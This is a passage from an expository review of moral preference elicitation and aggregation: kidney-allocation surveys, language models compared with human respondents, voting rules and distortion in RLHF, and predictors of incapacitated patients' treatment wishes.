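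Cousins and colleagues tested this model on 55 people from the repeated-question studies. It predicted about 90% of choices correctly in both datasets, compared with 90% in one and 89% in the other for an ordinary linear model. The gain was larger for simulated decision-makers (89% against 85%), but these followed the kind of rules the new model was built to capture. For one real participant, the fitted curves suggested that having any dependants mattered much more than how many, and that life-years mattered only when the patient had no dependants. The new model predicted 78% of this person's choices correctly, compared with 76% for the linear model.

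Two models can be almost equally accurate while using quite different rules to describe the same person's decisions, and I think this matters more than the richer model's small gain in accuracy. A committee that looked only at accuracy could not tell which rule it was adopting, and the rules would lead to different decisions in unusual cases, such as the patient with six dependants. The curves are also useful because people can read them. With real participants nobody knows the true rule, so a fitted threshold is only a hypothesis about how someone decides, but researchers can ask that person whether it is right.

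### Leaving a case undecided

Most kidney surveys make people choose one patient. *Indecision Modeling* (2020) studied indecision instead, using patients who differed in age, drinking and number of young dependants. *Who Gets the Kidney?* used data from that work to compare people with language models from 2024 and 2025, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In one version of the task, the respondent could flip a coin.

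People chose to flip a coin at broadly similar rates across the 14 pairs of patients. Nine of the pairs differed in only one respect, so people may not have done so only because the patients seemed closely matched. Some may have thought that a factor such as drinking should not affect who gets a kidney. If they had been forced to pick a patient, the survey would have recorded a preference when they meant to reject the comparison.

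The language models rarely flipped the coin. *Who Gets the Kidney?* also tried other wordings of the undecided option, including "I need more information", but the models used it far less than people did. Without that option, 17% of people's answers went against the majority choice, compared with 0.2% to 6% of the models' answers. This comparison is less informative because it compares many people with one model asked the same questions 60 times, and a single person asked 60 times might be just as consistent. The paper replies that a hospital would probably use one model repeatedly, so the spread of that model's answers is what matters.

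The models' choices nearly always matched people's on the easy pairs from the repeated-question studies, but often differed from the majority's on the controversial pairs. The models put more weight than people did on life-years and on how much the patient would be able to work, and less on waiting time.

Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a small set of examples, reduced some of these differences. The researchers took 40 decisions from each of 132 people, trained four smaller open models on the first 30 and tested them on the last 10. The table compares the percentage of decisions the models predicted correctly with that of a decision tree (a simple set of branching rules) trained on the same data.

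| | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must choose a patient | 54–58 | 69–77 | 78 |
| May flip a coin | 41–46 | 56–66 | 64 |

After fine-tuning, the language models did flip coins, but more than 60% of their flips came in cases where the person had chosen a patient, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped. They had learned that people are often undecided, but not which cases leave them undecided. Each person saw each case only once, so it is hard to say how much better any model could do. If people's indecision is as changeable as their choices, some of these errors are unavoidable.

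In practice, the decision tree's results may matter more than the fine-tuning gains, because the tree matched or nearly matched the best language model in both versions of the task and people can inspect its rules.

### Choosing better questions

Researchers can also try to learn more from each answer through active question selection, in which a computer uses a person's earlier answers to choose the next question, often the pair of options for which its current model's prediction is least certain. This can save respondents a lot of time, but those pairs are often close calls for the person too, and people's answers to close calls are the least stable.

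Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, used simulated respondents to compare active selection, which chooses questions based on earlier answers, with random selection. Active selection did better when the answers were only slightly noisy and the model had roughly the right form. It did about as well as random selection when respondents decided by rules very different from the model's. When respondents changed their preferences drastically and the cases had many features, active selection did no better than random selection, and sometimes worse, because it had chosen its questions based on answers that no longer applied. The simulations show when active selection could fail, but not how often it would fail with real people.

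Johnston, Blessenohl and colleagues (2023), in *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk*, tried active selection with real people. They asked people to compare whole policies by their outcomes, instead of asking which patient should get a critical-care bed during the Covid-19 pandemic.

The researchers randomly generated 25 policies that scored patients by age and by the number of days they had waited for a bed. They then used British data from April to July 2020 to simulate each policy's results. Participants saw 14 results for each policy: the life-years saved, the overall survival rate, and the chances of survival and of getting a bed for each of six age groups. Using simulated results has an advantage over asking about combinations of results that researchers have made up, because every option came from a policy that a hospital could carry out.

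The researchers kept the answers of 193 participants, who each answered ten questions selected by the computer and ten random ones. The selection method tracks every set of weights consistent with a person's answers so far, allowing for some mistakes. It then picks the question that should lead to the best recommendation if the least favourable of those sets is the true one. At the end, the computer recommended one policy based on the selected questions and another based on the random ones, and participants said which they preferred. Of the 155 who had a preference, 94 chose the policy from the selected questions and 61 chose the other. The difference of 33 people is 21% of the 155, which is the advantage Johnston and colleagues report.

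This is decent evidence that the selected questions were better than random ones, but it does not show that the recommended policy was anyone's favourite of the 25, or that participants had thought their answers through. The whole questionnaire took six and a half minutes on average, which is less than 20 seconds for each comparison of 28 numbers. About half the participants said they worked in healthcare, and the rest may have known little about critical care. Participants could say they were indifferent, and 46% did at least once. Johnston and colleagues suggest using the recommended policy as a starting point for further work, partly because people tend to trust a computer's recommendation too readily.

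Asking about whole policies removes one weakness of the patient surveys. Someone who favours younger patients in a pairwise comparison may not realise how few older patients would get a bed if a hospital applied that preference every day. The policy comparison shows them this effect. However, like the heart transplant questions, it does not cover how a policy treats individual patients.

Neither change gives people much time to think. The interview study proposes adding short discussions to surveys, and using citizens' assemblies, in which selected members of the public discuss an issue at length, when a community needs a shared policy. Of all the remedies, letting people deliberate before they answer is the most likely to produce considered judgements. It might well make answers less stable at first, since one conversation changed the minds of 4 people in 20. Researchers could test whether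 answers then settle by repeating the repeated-question studies after a period of discussion.

### What a correct prediction inherits

Even when someone has thought carefully about kidney allocation and a model predicts exactly what they would say about a new pair of patients, the prediction differs from the person's judgement. If the person were on a hospital committee, colleagues could ask for their reasons or raise a point the person had missed, and the person could change their mind. A model can only apply the pattern in the person's earlier answers, and the person may never learn that anyone has used it.

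Thirteen of the 20 people interviewed thought AI could be useful in kidney allocation, but 17 wanted people to use it cautiously and with significant human oversight. One worried that AI systems "don't have my thought process". Another liked following a computer's answer because it would spare them guilt, though that is also a reason for caution. These opinions come from one conversation with each person, so they are open to the same doubts as the answers about kidneys.

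Readable models offer a partial solution. Cousins and colleagues argue that where there is no correct answer to check a model against, people have to evaluate it by understanding how it decides. If someone reads the rule fitted to their choices and agrees that it should apply to new cases, there is more reason to treat its results as their judgement. That reason is their endorsement, not the rule's predictive accuracy, and it weakens over time as their views change or cases arise that they did not have in mind.

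A prediction cannot have more authority than the judgement it predicts, and how much authority that judgement has depends on the decision. A patient's considered refusal of a treatment normally settles whether doctors give it, so a correct prediction of that refusal would carry a lot of weight. A member of the public has no such authority over which of two strangers gets a kidney, and even their considered opinion, given in person, would be only one of many used to decide what the rule should be.

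## Combining the preferences of people who disagree

Suppose a health authority has asked 100 residents about a local service, their answers are stable, and a model predicts each resident's answers well. The residents still disagree, so the authority needs a rule for combining their answers. More data about the residents would not settle which rule is right.

People who fit preference models often choose how to combine conflicting preferences without noticing. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that the usual methods treat respondents as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around a shared truth. That makes sense when people are estimating a fact, such as how long a patient will live, but it makes little sense when 51 people want to close a hospital ward and 49 want to keep it, because neither group is mistaken. Bachmann,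 Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, argue that AI developers usually combine people's preferences implicitly or not at all, and that a few people make most of the important design choices. How to combine preferences is a moral choice because it determines how much a minority gets and whether a widely accepted option ranks above the majority's first choice.

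### What Arrow's theorem rules out

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. His theorem applies when there are at least three options and a finite number of voters (at least two), each of whom ranks all the options. The conditions are:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule gives a result for every possible combination of rankings.
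- Collective ordering: the result is always a complete ranking, possibly with ties but without cycles.
- Unanimity: if every voter ranks X above Y, the result does too.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the collective order of X and Y depends only on how each voter orders X and Y.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no voter whose strict preferences always prevail, whatever the others want.

No rule satisfies all five. For example, suppose a council takes a majority vote on each pair of options. A third of residents rank a library over a clinic over a park, a third rank the clinic over the park over the library, and a third rank the park over the library over the clinic. Two thirds then prefer the library to the clinic, two thirds prefer the clinic to the park, and two thirds prefer the park to the library. These majorities form a cycle, so the votes don't give the council a ranking even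 though every resident has a clear one.

The theorem means that every method of collective choice involves a trade-off, and a council can ask what that trade-off is. Collective choice can still work, and some rules can still be better than others.

| Method | What it gives up |
|---|---|
| Majority vote on each pair | A ranking without cycles |
| Borda count (points for each rival an option beats on each ballot) | Independence |
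| Copeland's rule (number of pairwise majorities an option wins) | Independence |
| Averaging everyone's weights | Independence, because the sizes of the weights also count |
| One linear Bradley-Terry model for everyone | Independence, and sometimes unanimity |
| Following one person picked at random | A fixed collective ranking |

The heart transplant researchers averaged people's weights, which assumes that a weight of 0.3 means as much from one person as from another. That assumption is hard to check, so averaging may not avoid Arrow's problem, even though it uses more information than rankings.

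### The voting rule inside a fitted model

A single Bradley-Terry model fitted to everyone's answers also works as a voting rule. If each option has its own score and people compare every pair equally often, the fitted scores rank the options in the same order as the Borda count.

Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. At the best fit, the expected number of comparisons an option wins equals the number it actually won. Against the same set of rivals, an option with a higher score always has more expected wins. Ranking options by score therefore gives the same order as ranking them by total actual wins, which are their Borda counts.

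Suppose the health authority could close a little-used ward (A), shorten its hours (B) or leave it as it is (C). Of the 100 residents, 51 rank A over B over C, and 49 rank B over C over A. A first place earns 2 points, a second place 1 and a third place 0.

| | Points from the 51 | Points from the 49 | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: close the ward | 102 | 0 | 102 |
| B: shorten its hours | 51 | 98 | 149 |
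| C: leave it as it is | 0 | 49 | 49 |

Suppose 51% of people rank three options A, B, C, and the other 49% rank them B, C, A. A would beat either alternative by 51 to 49 in a direct vote, but B wins the Borda count, which scores options by their rank. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these people's pairwise choices also puts B first. It predicts that 67% of people would choose B over A, although only 49% would, because it gives each option a single score and B's 100-to-0 win over C raises B's score.

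There is a good case for B. Everyone ranks it first or second, whereas 49 people rank A last. Many councillors would see shorter hours as the obvious compromise.

However, A lost even though a majority preferred it to every alternative, and nobody had decided that broad acceptance should outweigh a majority. The result also depends on C, which all 100 people rank below B. Without C, A wins by 51 to 49, so whoever writes the list of options can change the winner by adding one that nobody would choose. Adding several slightly different versions of C would extend B's lead. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to options with many near-duplicates, but somebody then has to decide which options count as near-duplicates.

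Even a step that looks like data cleaning can change the winner. Some developers replace people's answers about each pair with the majority's answer before they fit the model. Halpern and colleagues note that this produces Copeland's rule. Here it puts A first because A wins two pairwise majorities and B wins only one. An authority that commissions a preference model should therefore fix the list of options in advance and check which option wins under several rules. If the winners differ, its members should choose between the rules in public.

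### Letting the models vote

In virtual democracy, a computer learns a model of each stakeholder and the models vote on each new case. This suits decisions that are too frequent or too urgent for a real vote. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, set out four steps:

1. People compare pairs of options.
2. The computer learns a model of each person's preferences.
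3. It combines these into one summary model.
4. When a new case arises, it uses the summary to predict how people would rank the options, and applies a voting rule to those rankings.

"A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making" tests its method on 18.25 million comparisons by 1.3 million visitors to the Moral Machine, a website about dilemmas for self-driving cars, or about 14 comparisons per visitor. The paper also proves that, for its type of summary model of voters' preferences, almost any familiar voting rule would choose the option with the highest score in the summary.

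This moves the hard choice of a voting rule to the third step, where the system builds the summary by averaging people's weights. That averaging settles their disagreements before the vote.

WeBuildAI, which Lee and colleagues designed with an American food charity, models each stakeholder separately and then holds a vote among the models. The charity's volunteers collect donated food and take it to organisations that distribute it. According to *Learning Social Welfare Functions* (2024), which reuses the data, Lee and colleagues learned models of 18 stakeholders from among the donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and charity staff. The models score hundreds of possible recipients on eight features, including travel time, the local poverty rate and the number of weeks since the last donation. For each decision, each model ranks the recipients, and the system combines the rankings by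 Borda count. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) suggests the same design for AI systems built from many people's models.

The Borda count is a sensible choice here because the stakeholders' first choices could be scattered across hundreds of possible recipients, and the charity needs a destination that most stakeholders find acceptable. But whether more food reaches poor neighbourhoods depends on how much the stakeholders care about poverty compared with travel time, and on who counts as a stakeholder. The people who eat the food are not one of the four groups, so they depend on the recipient organisations to represent them. A council that copied the design would need to decide who gets a model before choosing a voting rule.

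### How averaging can silence a minority

Suppose 60 residents want a council to favour projects near the town centre, and 40 want it to favour distant ones. If the 60 give closeness a weight of +1 and the 40 give it −1, the average is +0.2. That ranks projects in the same order as a weight of +1, so the 60 get their way every time, and nobody reading the final formula could tell that the 40 had taken part.

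Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, analysed what happens when the groups are not exact opposites. They treat each group's weights as an arrow of equal length. Only the direction of the average arrow matters, because doubling every weight does not change any ranking. If new cases are spread evenly in all directions, the share of pairs on which two groups disagree equals the angle between their arrows divided by 180 degrees. The table applies their method to a 40% minority and compares it with an alternative called the angular mean.

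| Angle between the groups | Pairs in dispute | Disputes the minority wins, ordinary average | Disputes the minority wins, angular mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 17% | 40% | 40% |
| 90° | 50% | 37% | 40% |
| 150° | 83% | 26% | 40% |
| 170° | 94% | 11% | 40% |
| 180° | 100% | 0% | 40% |

Under the ordinary average, the more the minority disagrees with the majority, the smaller the share of disputes it wins, so it has the least influence when it has the most at stake.

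The angular mean comes from *The End Justifies the Mean* (Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026). It minimises the squared angles to people's arrows, whereas the ordinary average minimises the squared distances. With two groups, it lies 40% of the way round from the majority's arrow to the minority's. Baharav and colleagues proved that, for any number of groups, each group agrees with the resulting rankings on at least its own share of all pairs in the long run. The proof again assumes that cases are spread evenly. The angular mean is still one fixed set of weights that anyone can read.

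It is less clear how often the ordinary average does this much harm in practice. Baharav and colleagues compared five rules on data from the Moral Machine, a kidney study and WeBuildAI. People's weights were similar enough that every rule easily gave each group its share. The angular mean did much better than the ordinary average only after they selected parts of the data with more disagreement.

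This should somewhat reassure anyone who has already averaged weights, but people's preferences can also look alike because the survey respondents were similar or the questions left out the features they disagree about. A health authority could check by fitting a separate model to each group of concern, such as rural patients, and counting how often the final formula makes the same choice as that group's model when groups disagree.

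### Sharing out repeated decisions

A council that makes many decisions could instead give a minority its share of them. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (Chandak, Goel and Peters, 2024) studies voters who say which options they approve of in each round. Suppose there are 100 decisions, and 60 voters always approve one option while 40 always approve another. Choosing the more popular option every time gives the 60 voters every decision. Chandak and colleagues look for rules under which a group of 40% of voters who always agree will approve of at least 40 of the 100 decisions.

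One such rule, Sequential Phragmén, assigns each decision a load of 1, which the people who get their way share. The council picks the option whose supporters would have the smallest total load per person, counting this decision. In the first round, the load would be 1/60 each for the majority and 1/40 each for the minority, so the majority wins. In the second round, the majority's total would rise to 2/60 each, which is more than 1/40, so the minority wins. Over every five decisions, the majority gets three and the minority two. The council can use this rule even if it cannot predict future decisions.

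These rules count every decision equally, however important it is. A group with 40% of the voters could win 40 decisions about benches and lose 60 about schools. The guarantee also shrinks for groups whose members agree less often. If the 40% group agrees in only half of the 100 rounds, it is guaranteed about 20 decisions.

Taking turns is easier to defend for grants to neighbourhoods than for treatment of patients. A hospital could hardly justify denying a patient a kidney that she would have received last week, when it was the other group's turn. The angular mean avoids this problem because it scores all patients by the same weights. However, Baharav and colleagues proved that no fixed linear formula can guarantee every group its share within each batch of cases, although the shortfall shrinks quickly as batches get larger.

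Proportional rules can also work with virtual voters. Chandak and colleagues trained a separate model for each country in the Moral Machine data and used the models as voters. Unless the countries' preferences were already very similar, this gave much fairer results than one model trained on everyone's data.

### Strategic answers

People who know how an authority will combine their answers may have a reason to misreport them. In the ward example, the 51 who want closure could pretend to rank A first, C second and B last. A would then win with a Borda count of 102, against 100 for C and 98 for B. If the 49 expected this and tried to block A by putting C first, C would win with 149 points, even though all 100 people prefer B to C.

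A better voting rule would not remove the problem entirely. In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that when three or more options could win, any rule that doesn't involve chance is either a dictatorship or one where someone can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences.

People can also manipulate an average by misreporting their preferences. Suppose 60% of people think only urgency should matter and 40% think only waiting time should. Honest answers give average weights of 0.6 on urgency and 0.4 on waiting time. But the majority could report a weight of 0.75 on urgency and −0.67 on waiting time, as if a long wait should count against a patient. The negative weight cancels out the minority's answers, so the average ranks patients by urgency alone. The minority can do no better than answer honestly. Feffer and colleagues proved that the majority wins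 every dispute whenever the two groups reach a pure-strategy equilibrium, in which neither would gain by changing its own report. Sometimes no such equilibrium exists, and each group continues to have reasons to change its answers.

Most survey respondents probably don't answer strategically, since they compare pairs of patients and do not see the weights. Organised groups are a more realistic concern, especially in small exercises. The lung exercise in the United States had only 196 participants, so a professional body that briefed 30 of its members could have had a noticeable effect. Publishing the method in advance helps people hold an authority to account, but it also makes it easier for groups to influence the result.

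Some rules reduce the incentive to exaggerate. On a single scale, such as the weight for waiting time, the median resists exaggeration because someone already above it cannot raise it by asking for more. With several weights, taking the median of each one protects against manipulation by individuals but not by coordinated groups, as Feffer (2023) explains in a summary of the same work. Using the preferences of one person picked at random removes the incentive altogether, but people may not want a stranger to decide for them.

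Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Population-Proportional Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, propose a compromise that estimates what share of people would rank each option first, then chooses one by a lottery that reflects those shares. They proved that a group's size limits how much it can gain by misreporting its preferences. A council might accept a lottery for deciding which street to repair first, but probably not for deciding whether to close a hospital.

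### How much welfare a rule can lose

Rankings do not show how strongly people prefer one option to another. Suppose we could measure how good each option is for each person on a scale from 0 to 1. In the ward example, the 51 might value closure at 1 and shorter hours at 0.9, while the 49 value closure at 0 and shorter hours at 1. Closure then averages 0.51 and shorter hours average 0.95. Alternatively, the 51 might value shorter hours at only 0.1, and the 49 might value them at only 0.2. Closure still averages 0.51, but shorter hours now average 0.15. Shorter hours are much better in the first case and closure is much better in the second, even though the rankings are the same.

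Distortion measures how badly a rule can do because of this missing information:

distortion of a rule = the largest possible value of (average utility of the best option) / (average utility of the option the rule picks)

"Utility" here means the value from 0 to 1, and the maximum is over every population the assumptions allow. A rule with a distortion of 1 always selects the best option, while a rule with a distortion of 3 could produce as little as a third of the achievable welfare.

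Surprisingly, some inconsistency in people's answers helps. As the repeated kidney questions showed, people waver more between options they value about equally. The size of an option's win therefore carries some information about how strongly people feel. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, assume that each person follows their own Bradley-Terry model, in which a number β sets how reliably they choose what is better for them. At β = 5, someone picks an option worth 0.5 more to them about 92% of the time. If each person answers one question, no method can guarantee a distortion below:

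(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

This is about 1.1 at β = 1 and 2.5 at β = 5, and surveying more people does not reduce it.

Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, proved under similar assumptions that the Borda count and Copeland's rule have at most twice this distortion, however many options there are. Choosing the option with the most first places can do far worse when there are many options. The Borda count and Copeland's rule would have no such limit if people always ranked options exactly by their value, without noise. Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice*, limit distortion in the noiseless case by assuming that utility is a weighted sum of a few features. The distortion of their best lottery grows with the square root of the number of features and does not depend on the number of options.

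These results suggest that a council with many proposals would do better to ask people to compare or rank them than to ask only for a favourite. Asking each person more than one question, and recording which answers came from the same person, also helps. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that, under some conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to recover how preferences vary across a population, but one is not.

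### Whether preference optimisation serves the average person

Gölz and colleagues also studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way to train language models on people's comparisons. RLHF fits one Bradley-Terry model to everyone's answers, then trains the language model to produce higher-scoring responses while limiting how far it can move from a starting version. They proved that with this limit, the distortion can grow exponentially with β. It can even be unbounded at a fixed β if the way developers pair responses for comparison is sufficiently skewed. An alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, looks for a mix of responses that no other permitted mix would beat on average in direct comparisons. It achieves the lowest distortion that any method can guarantee.

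*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) gives a more favourable account of RLHF. Haghtalab co-wrote both papers. Their results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions.

| | Gölz and colleagues | Oko and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| How people answer | Each person has their own Bradley-Terry model | The same |
| Responses that people compare | Can be very unlike those the starting model usually gives | Differ from them by a limited amount |
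| Extreme scores | Kept | Clipped |
| Worst case for RLHF | Exponential in β, or unlimited | Roughly proportional to β when the responses match |

Oko and colleagues trace the exponential loss to a mismatch between the responses people compared and the responses the starting model tends to give. When there is some mismatch, the distortion is typically roughly proportional to β times a measure of that mismatch. The lay summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* concludes that disagreement among users alone does not usually cause RLHF to break down.

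Both papers are about language models, but a similar lesson plausibly applies to a health authority that can change its policy only in small steps. It should ask people mainly about policies close to the current one, because answers about very different policies may be a poor guide to small changes.

A guarantee about average utility also doesn't protect every group. Closing the ward gives an average utility of 0.51 even though 49 people get nothing. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the guarantee to every group on a list, including groups that overlap, by letting the system give different people different results. In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, the average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08 with this method, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. An authority could use this approach to set clinic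 hours for each district if it knows who belongs to which group, but not to decide where to build the only hospital, because that decision has to be the same for everyone.

### Unanimous preferences that a formula reverses

The link between Bradley-Terry models and the Borda count holds when every option has its own score. Most practical systems instead calculate scores from features so that they can score new options. Rankings based on these scores can violate even the unanimity condition.

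Sometimes the formula cannot represent what people want. Suppose a council scores speed limits by multiplying the speed by a single weight, and every resident prefers 30 mph to both 20 and 40. This linear score either rises or falls steadily with speed, so it must rank 20 or 40 first. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, use an abstract version of this example, in which a linear score can produce only two of the six possible rankings of the three options.

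*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) showed that a linear model fitted to everyone's answers can score option Y above option X when everyone prefers X, even if a linear score could express each person's ranking. The model can also reverse majority preferences. As Halpern and colleagues explain, one set of weights has to fit all the comparisons at once. Pairs of very different options, and kinds of pair that come up often, influence the weights most, so the model can reverse a unanimous preference between two similar options.

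*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* offers a rule that avoids both failures when a linear score can express each person's ranking. The rule fills the collective ranking from the top in Copeland order, which sorts options by how many others they beat in head-to-head majority votes. It skips any option whose placement would contradict a unanimous preference or create a ranking that no linear score could produce.

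Other remedies have only partly worked. According to Nasipuri and colleagues, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) found that curved formulas of limited complexity fail in the same ways. Spreading the comparisons evenly over all directions can restore unanimity but not majority preferences. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) adds that an even spread is not enough for the Bradley-Terry model if some pairs differ by more than others.

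Nasipuri and colleagues instead add a correction to each option's linear score and look for the smallest corrections that satisfy the conditions. Large corrections suggest that no linear formula fits what people want. But a new option has no correction, so the system must score it by the linear formula alone. The researchers therefore designed a second method to improve that formula, which produced 16% fewer violations than ordinary fitting on one set of real preferences.

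A health authority can check for this problem by listing the pairs on which all or nearly all respondents agreed and seeing whether the formula ranks them the same way. It could also fit a separate model to each person and average the weights. Averaging never reverses a preference that all the models share, because an option that scores higher in every model also has the higher average score. But a minority may still never get its way when groups disagree, so the authority would still need to count how often each group does.

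## Predicting what an incapacitated patient would choose

A decision about one patient's own treatment should follow that patient's wishes, so it needs no voting rule. The difficulty is finding out what those wishes are. According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026), between a quarter and a third of adults in hospital lack the capacity to decide when a key decision about their treatment comes up.

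*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of S, a 26-year-old woman whose heart stops at home. An ambulance crew revives her, but six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on tube feeding. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents strongly disagree about whether she would want the feeding to continue.

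### How well surrogates do

Doctors and families generally apply three standards in order. They first follow any wishes the patient expressed while still able to decide, ideally in an advance directive, a document that sets out which treatments the person would accept or who should decide for them. If there are no such wishes, a surrogate, often a relative, uses substituted judgement, which means choosing as the patient would have chosen. If nobody knows enough about the patient's values to do that, the surrogate applies the best-interests standard and chooses what would benefit the patient most. Most people never write a directive, and many directives are too vague for the decision at hand, so many decisions depend on substituted judgement.

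Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, summarise a systematic review of how accurately surrogates predict patients' treatment choices. The review covered 16 studies, with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates and 151 hypothetical scenarios. In one scenario, the patient has been in a coma for months after a stroke and is unlikely to wake. Patients said whether they would want doctors to restart their heart in that situation, and their surrogates separately predicted the answer. Across all the studies, surrogates were right about 68% of the time. Surrogates the patient had picked did no better than the next of kin, and physicians did worse than either.

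The review also found that talking about treatment beforehand did not make surrogates more accurate, but this is less certain. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a later review, found a median accuracy of 71% (range 33% to 100%). It includes two studies from the 1990s in which surrogates who had heard the patient's views predicted more accurately.

Accuracy in real decisions could be lower than these figures, since surrogates in the studies were not grieving or short of time. Surrogates' own values may also make their predictions less accurate. Psychiatric News' *Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients* (2026) reports a study in which surrogates' assumptions about life with dementia seemed to influence what they recommended.

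Earp and colleagues describe surrogates as only slightly better than chance, which seems too harsh if chance means a coin toss that is right half the time. Comparing surrogates with a rule that predicts the most common choice for every patient is more informative, because a coin toss is easy to beat.

### Predicting from people like the patient

Shalowitz and colleagues tested a rule of this kind. It predicts that patients want life-saving treatment if they have at least a 1% chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and don't want it otherwise. In the published scenarios detailed enough to apply it, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and surrogates were right 78.4% of the time. Both figures are well above 68%, probably because these scenarios were easier than the rest.

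The rule used no information about any individual, so the tie suggests that knowing the patient did not make surrogates more accurate overall. However, the two methods make different mistakes, so they can treat people with unusual views very differently even when their average accuracy is the same. In one national survey, 75% of 1,311 American adults said they would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. The rule is wrong about all of the other 25%, whereas a relative who knows that the patient is devout, for example, might get some of them right.

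In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a patient preference predictor (PPP), which would replace the single rule with a statistical model. As Funer and Hempeler describe it, researchers would survey a large sample of the public about their age, gender, religion, education, health, values and experience of illness, and ask what treatment they would want in many scenarios. The model would learn which characteristics go with which answers. A doctor would then enter a patient's characteristics and condition and receive an estimate, such as an 80% chance that the patient would refuse the treatment. For S, the estimate might be that most young women of her background would not want tube feeding to continue.

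Rid and Wendler suggested three ways to use the estimate. The surrogate and doctors could consider it as part of their discussion. It could also be a weak default, which applies unless the surrogate objects, or a strong default, which applies unless there are compelling reasons to think it contradicts the patient's values. The strong default comes close to making the estimate binding, because a surrogate who merely disagreed with it could not overrule it. A later proposal would give an "autonomy algorithm" authority over the decision, ahead of relatives, when the patient has no legally authorised surrogate.

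### A model of one patient

Earp and colleagues proposed a personalised version, the P4, which would learn from information about the patient. They list several possible sources:

- Emails, blog posts, social media posts and records of past treatment decisions.
- Answers the patient gave, while competent, to questions about hypothetical treatments.
- Choices the patient made in experiments or phone games that force trade-offs, such as a longer life against less pain.
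- Relatives' answers about what the patient would want.

Developers would turn this material into text and fine-tune a language model on it, so that the model's output reflected the patient's views as well as general patterns of language. They could give medical records more influence than shopping history by training on them more times. The starting model could be a general one, or one already trained on population surveys like those for the PPP. Ideally the patient would have given permission in advance, but if not, the surrogate could give it.

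The surrogate could then query the model about the decision. Its output would include the treatment the patient would probably choose, how the patient would want the decision made (for instance, how much say the family should have), and how certain and strong those preferences were. In S's case, a P4 might predict from her own writing that she would want tube feeding to continue, even if most similar women would not.

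Nobody has published a test of this system. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues say they have not yet completed a detailed prototype. They argue for building a P4 because it could beat surrogates, reduce relatives' distress and respect autonomy better than a PPP, but the closest evidence for these claims comes from simpler systems.

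### What the tests found

In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, Starke and colleagues (2025) built the first patient preference predictor to use machine learning. They used a representative survey of 1,811 older people in Switzerland to predict whether each person would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) if their heart stopped. One model used demographic facts, another used the kind of data found in health records, and a third added more detailed information about the person's preferences. All three predicted people's answers better than their partners did.

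In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025) tested something closer to a P4 with 15 people in Singapore. Participants chose the activities and goals of care that mattered most to them, and rated how much pain and expense they would accept to live longer. They then read five scenarios, ranging from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life, and chose whether they would want CPR in each. After each choice they saw what the language model GPT-4o recommended for them and why, and their feedback went into the instructions for the next round. The researchers did not fine-tune the model or use anyone's emails.

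| Test | Correct predictions | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Shalowitz and colleagues: one rule for everyone | 78.5% | Surrogates: 78.4% |
| Starke and colleagues: 1,811 people | Up to 70.6% | Predicting "yes" for everyone: about 65% |
| Sim and colleagues: 75 choices by 15 people | 74.7% | Most common choice in each scenario: 70.7% |

The 65% comes from another analysis of the Swiss survey, *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation* (Meier, Vilpert and colleagues, 2024), in which 65.2% of respondents wanted CPR. The samples may differ a little, but predictions using all the data about each person seem to have been only about 5 percentage points more accurate than predicting "yes" for everyone.

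Meier and colleagues also found that only 9.3% of respondents knew roughly how likely a 70-year-old is to survive CPR outside a hospital, and that people who overestimated the chances were more likely to want CPR. A model that predicts these answers correctly will therefore sometimes predict a choice based on a mistaken belief, which a doctor could correct only while the patient still has capacity.

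Sim and colleagues report 86.7% agreement, which is higher than the figure in the table because it counts all 65 cases in which participants accepted the recommendation after reading it. In 9 of those cases they had first chosen the opposite, so the model matched only 56 of their 75 original choices. Picking the most common choice in each scenario would have matched 53. Those common choices were known only after participants had answered, which favors this method over the model, but a lead of three choices is still too small to show that the personal information helped.

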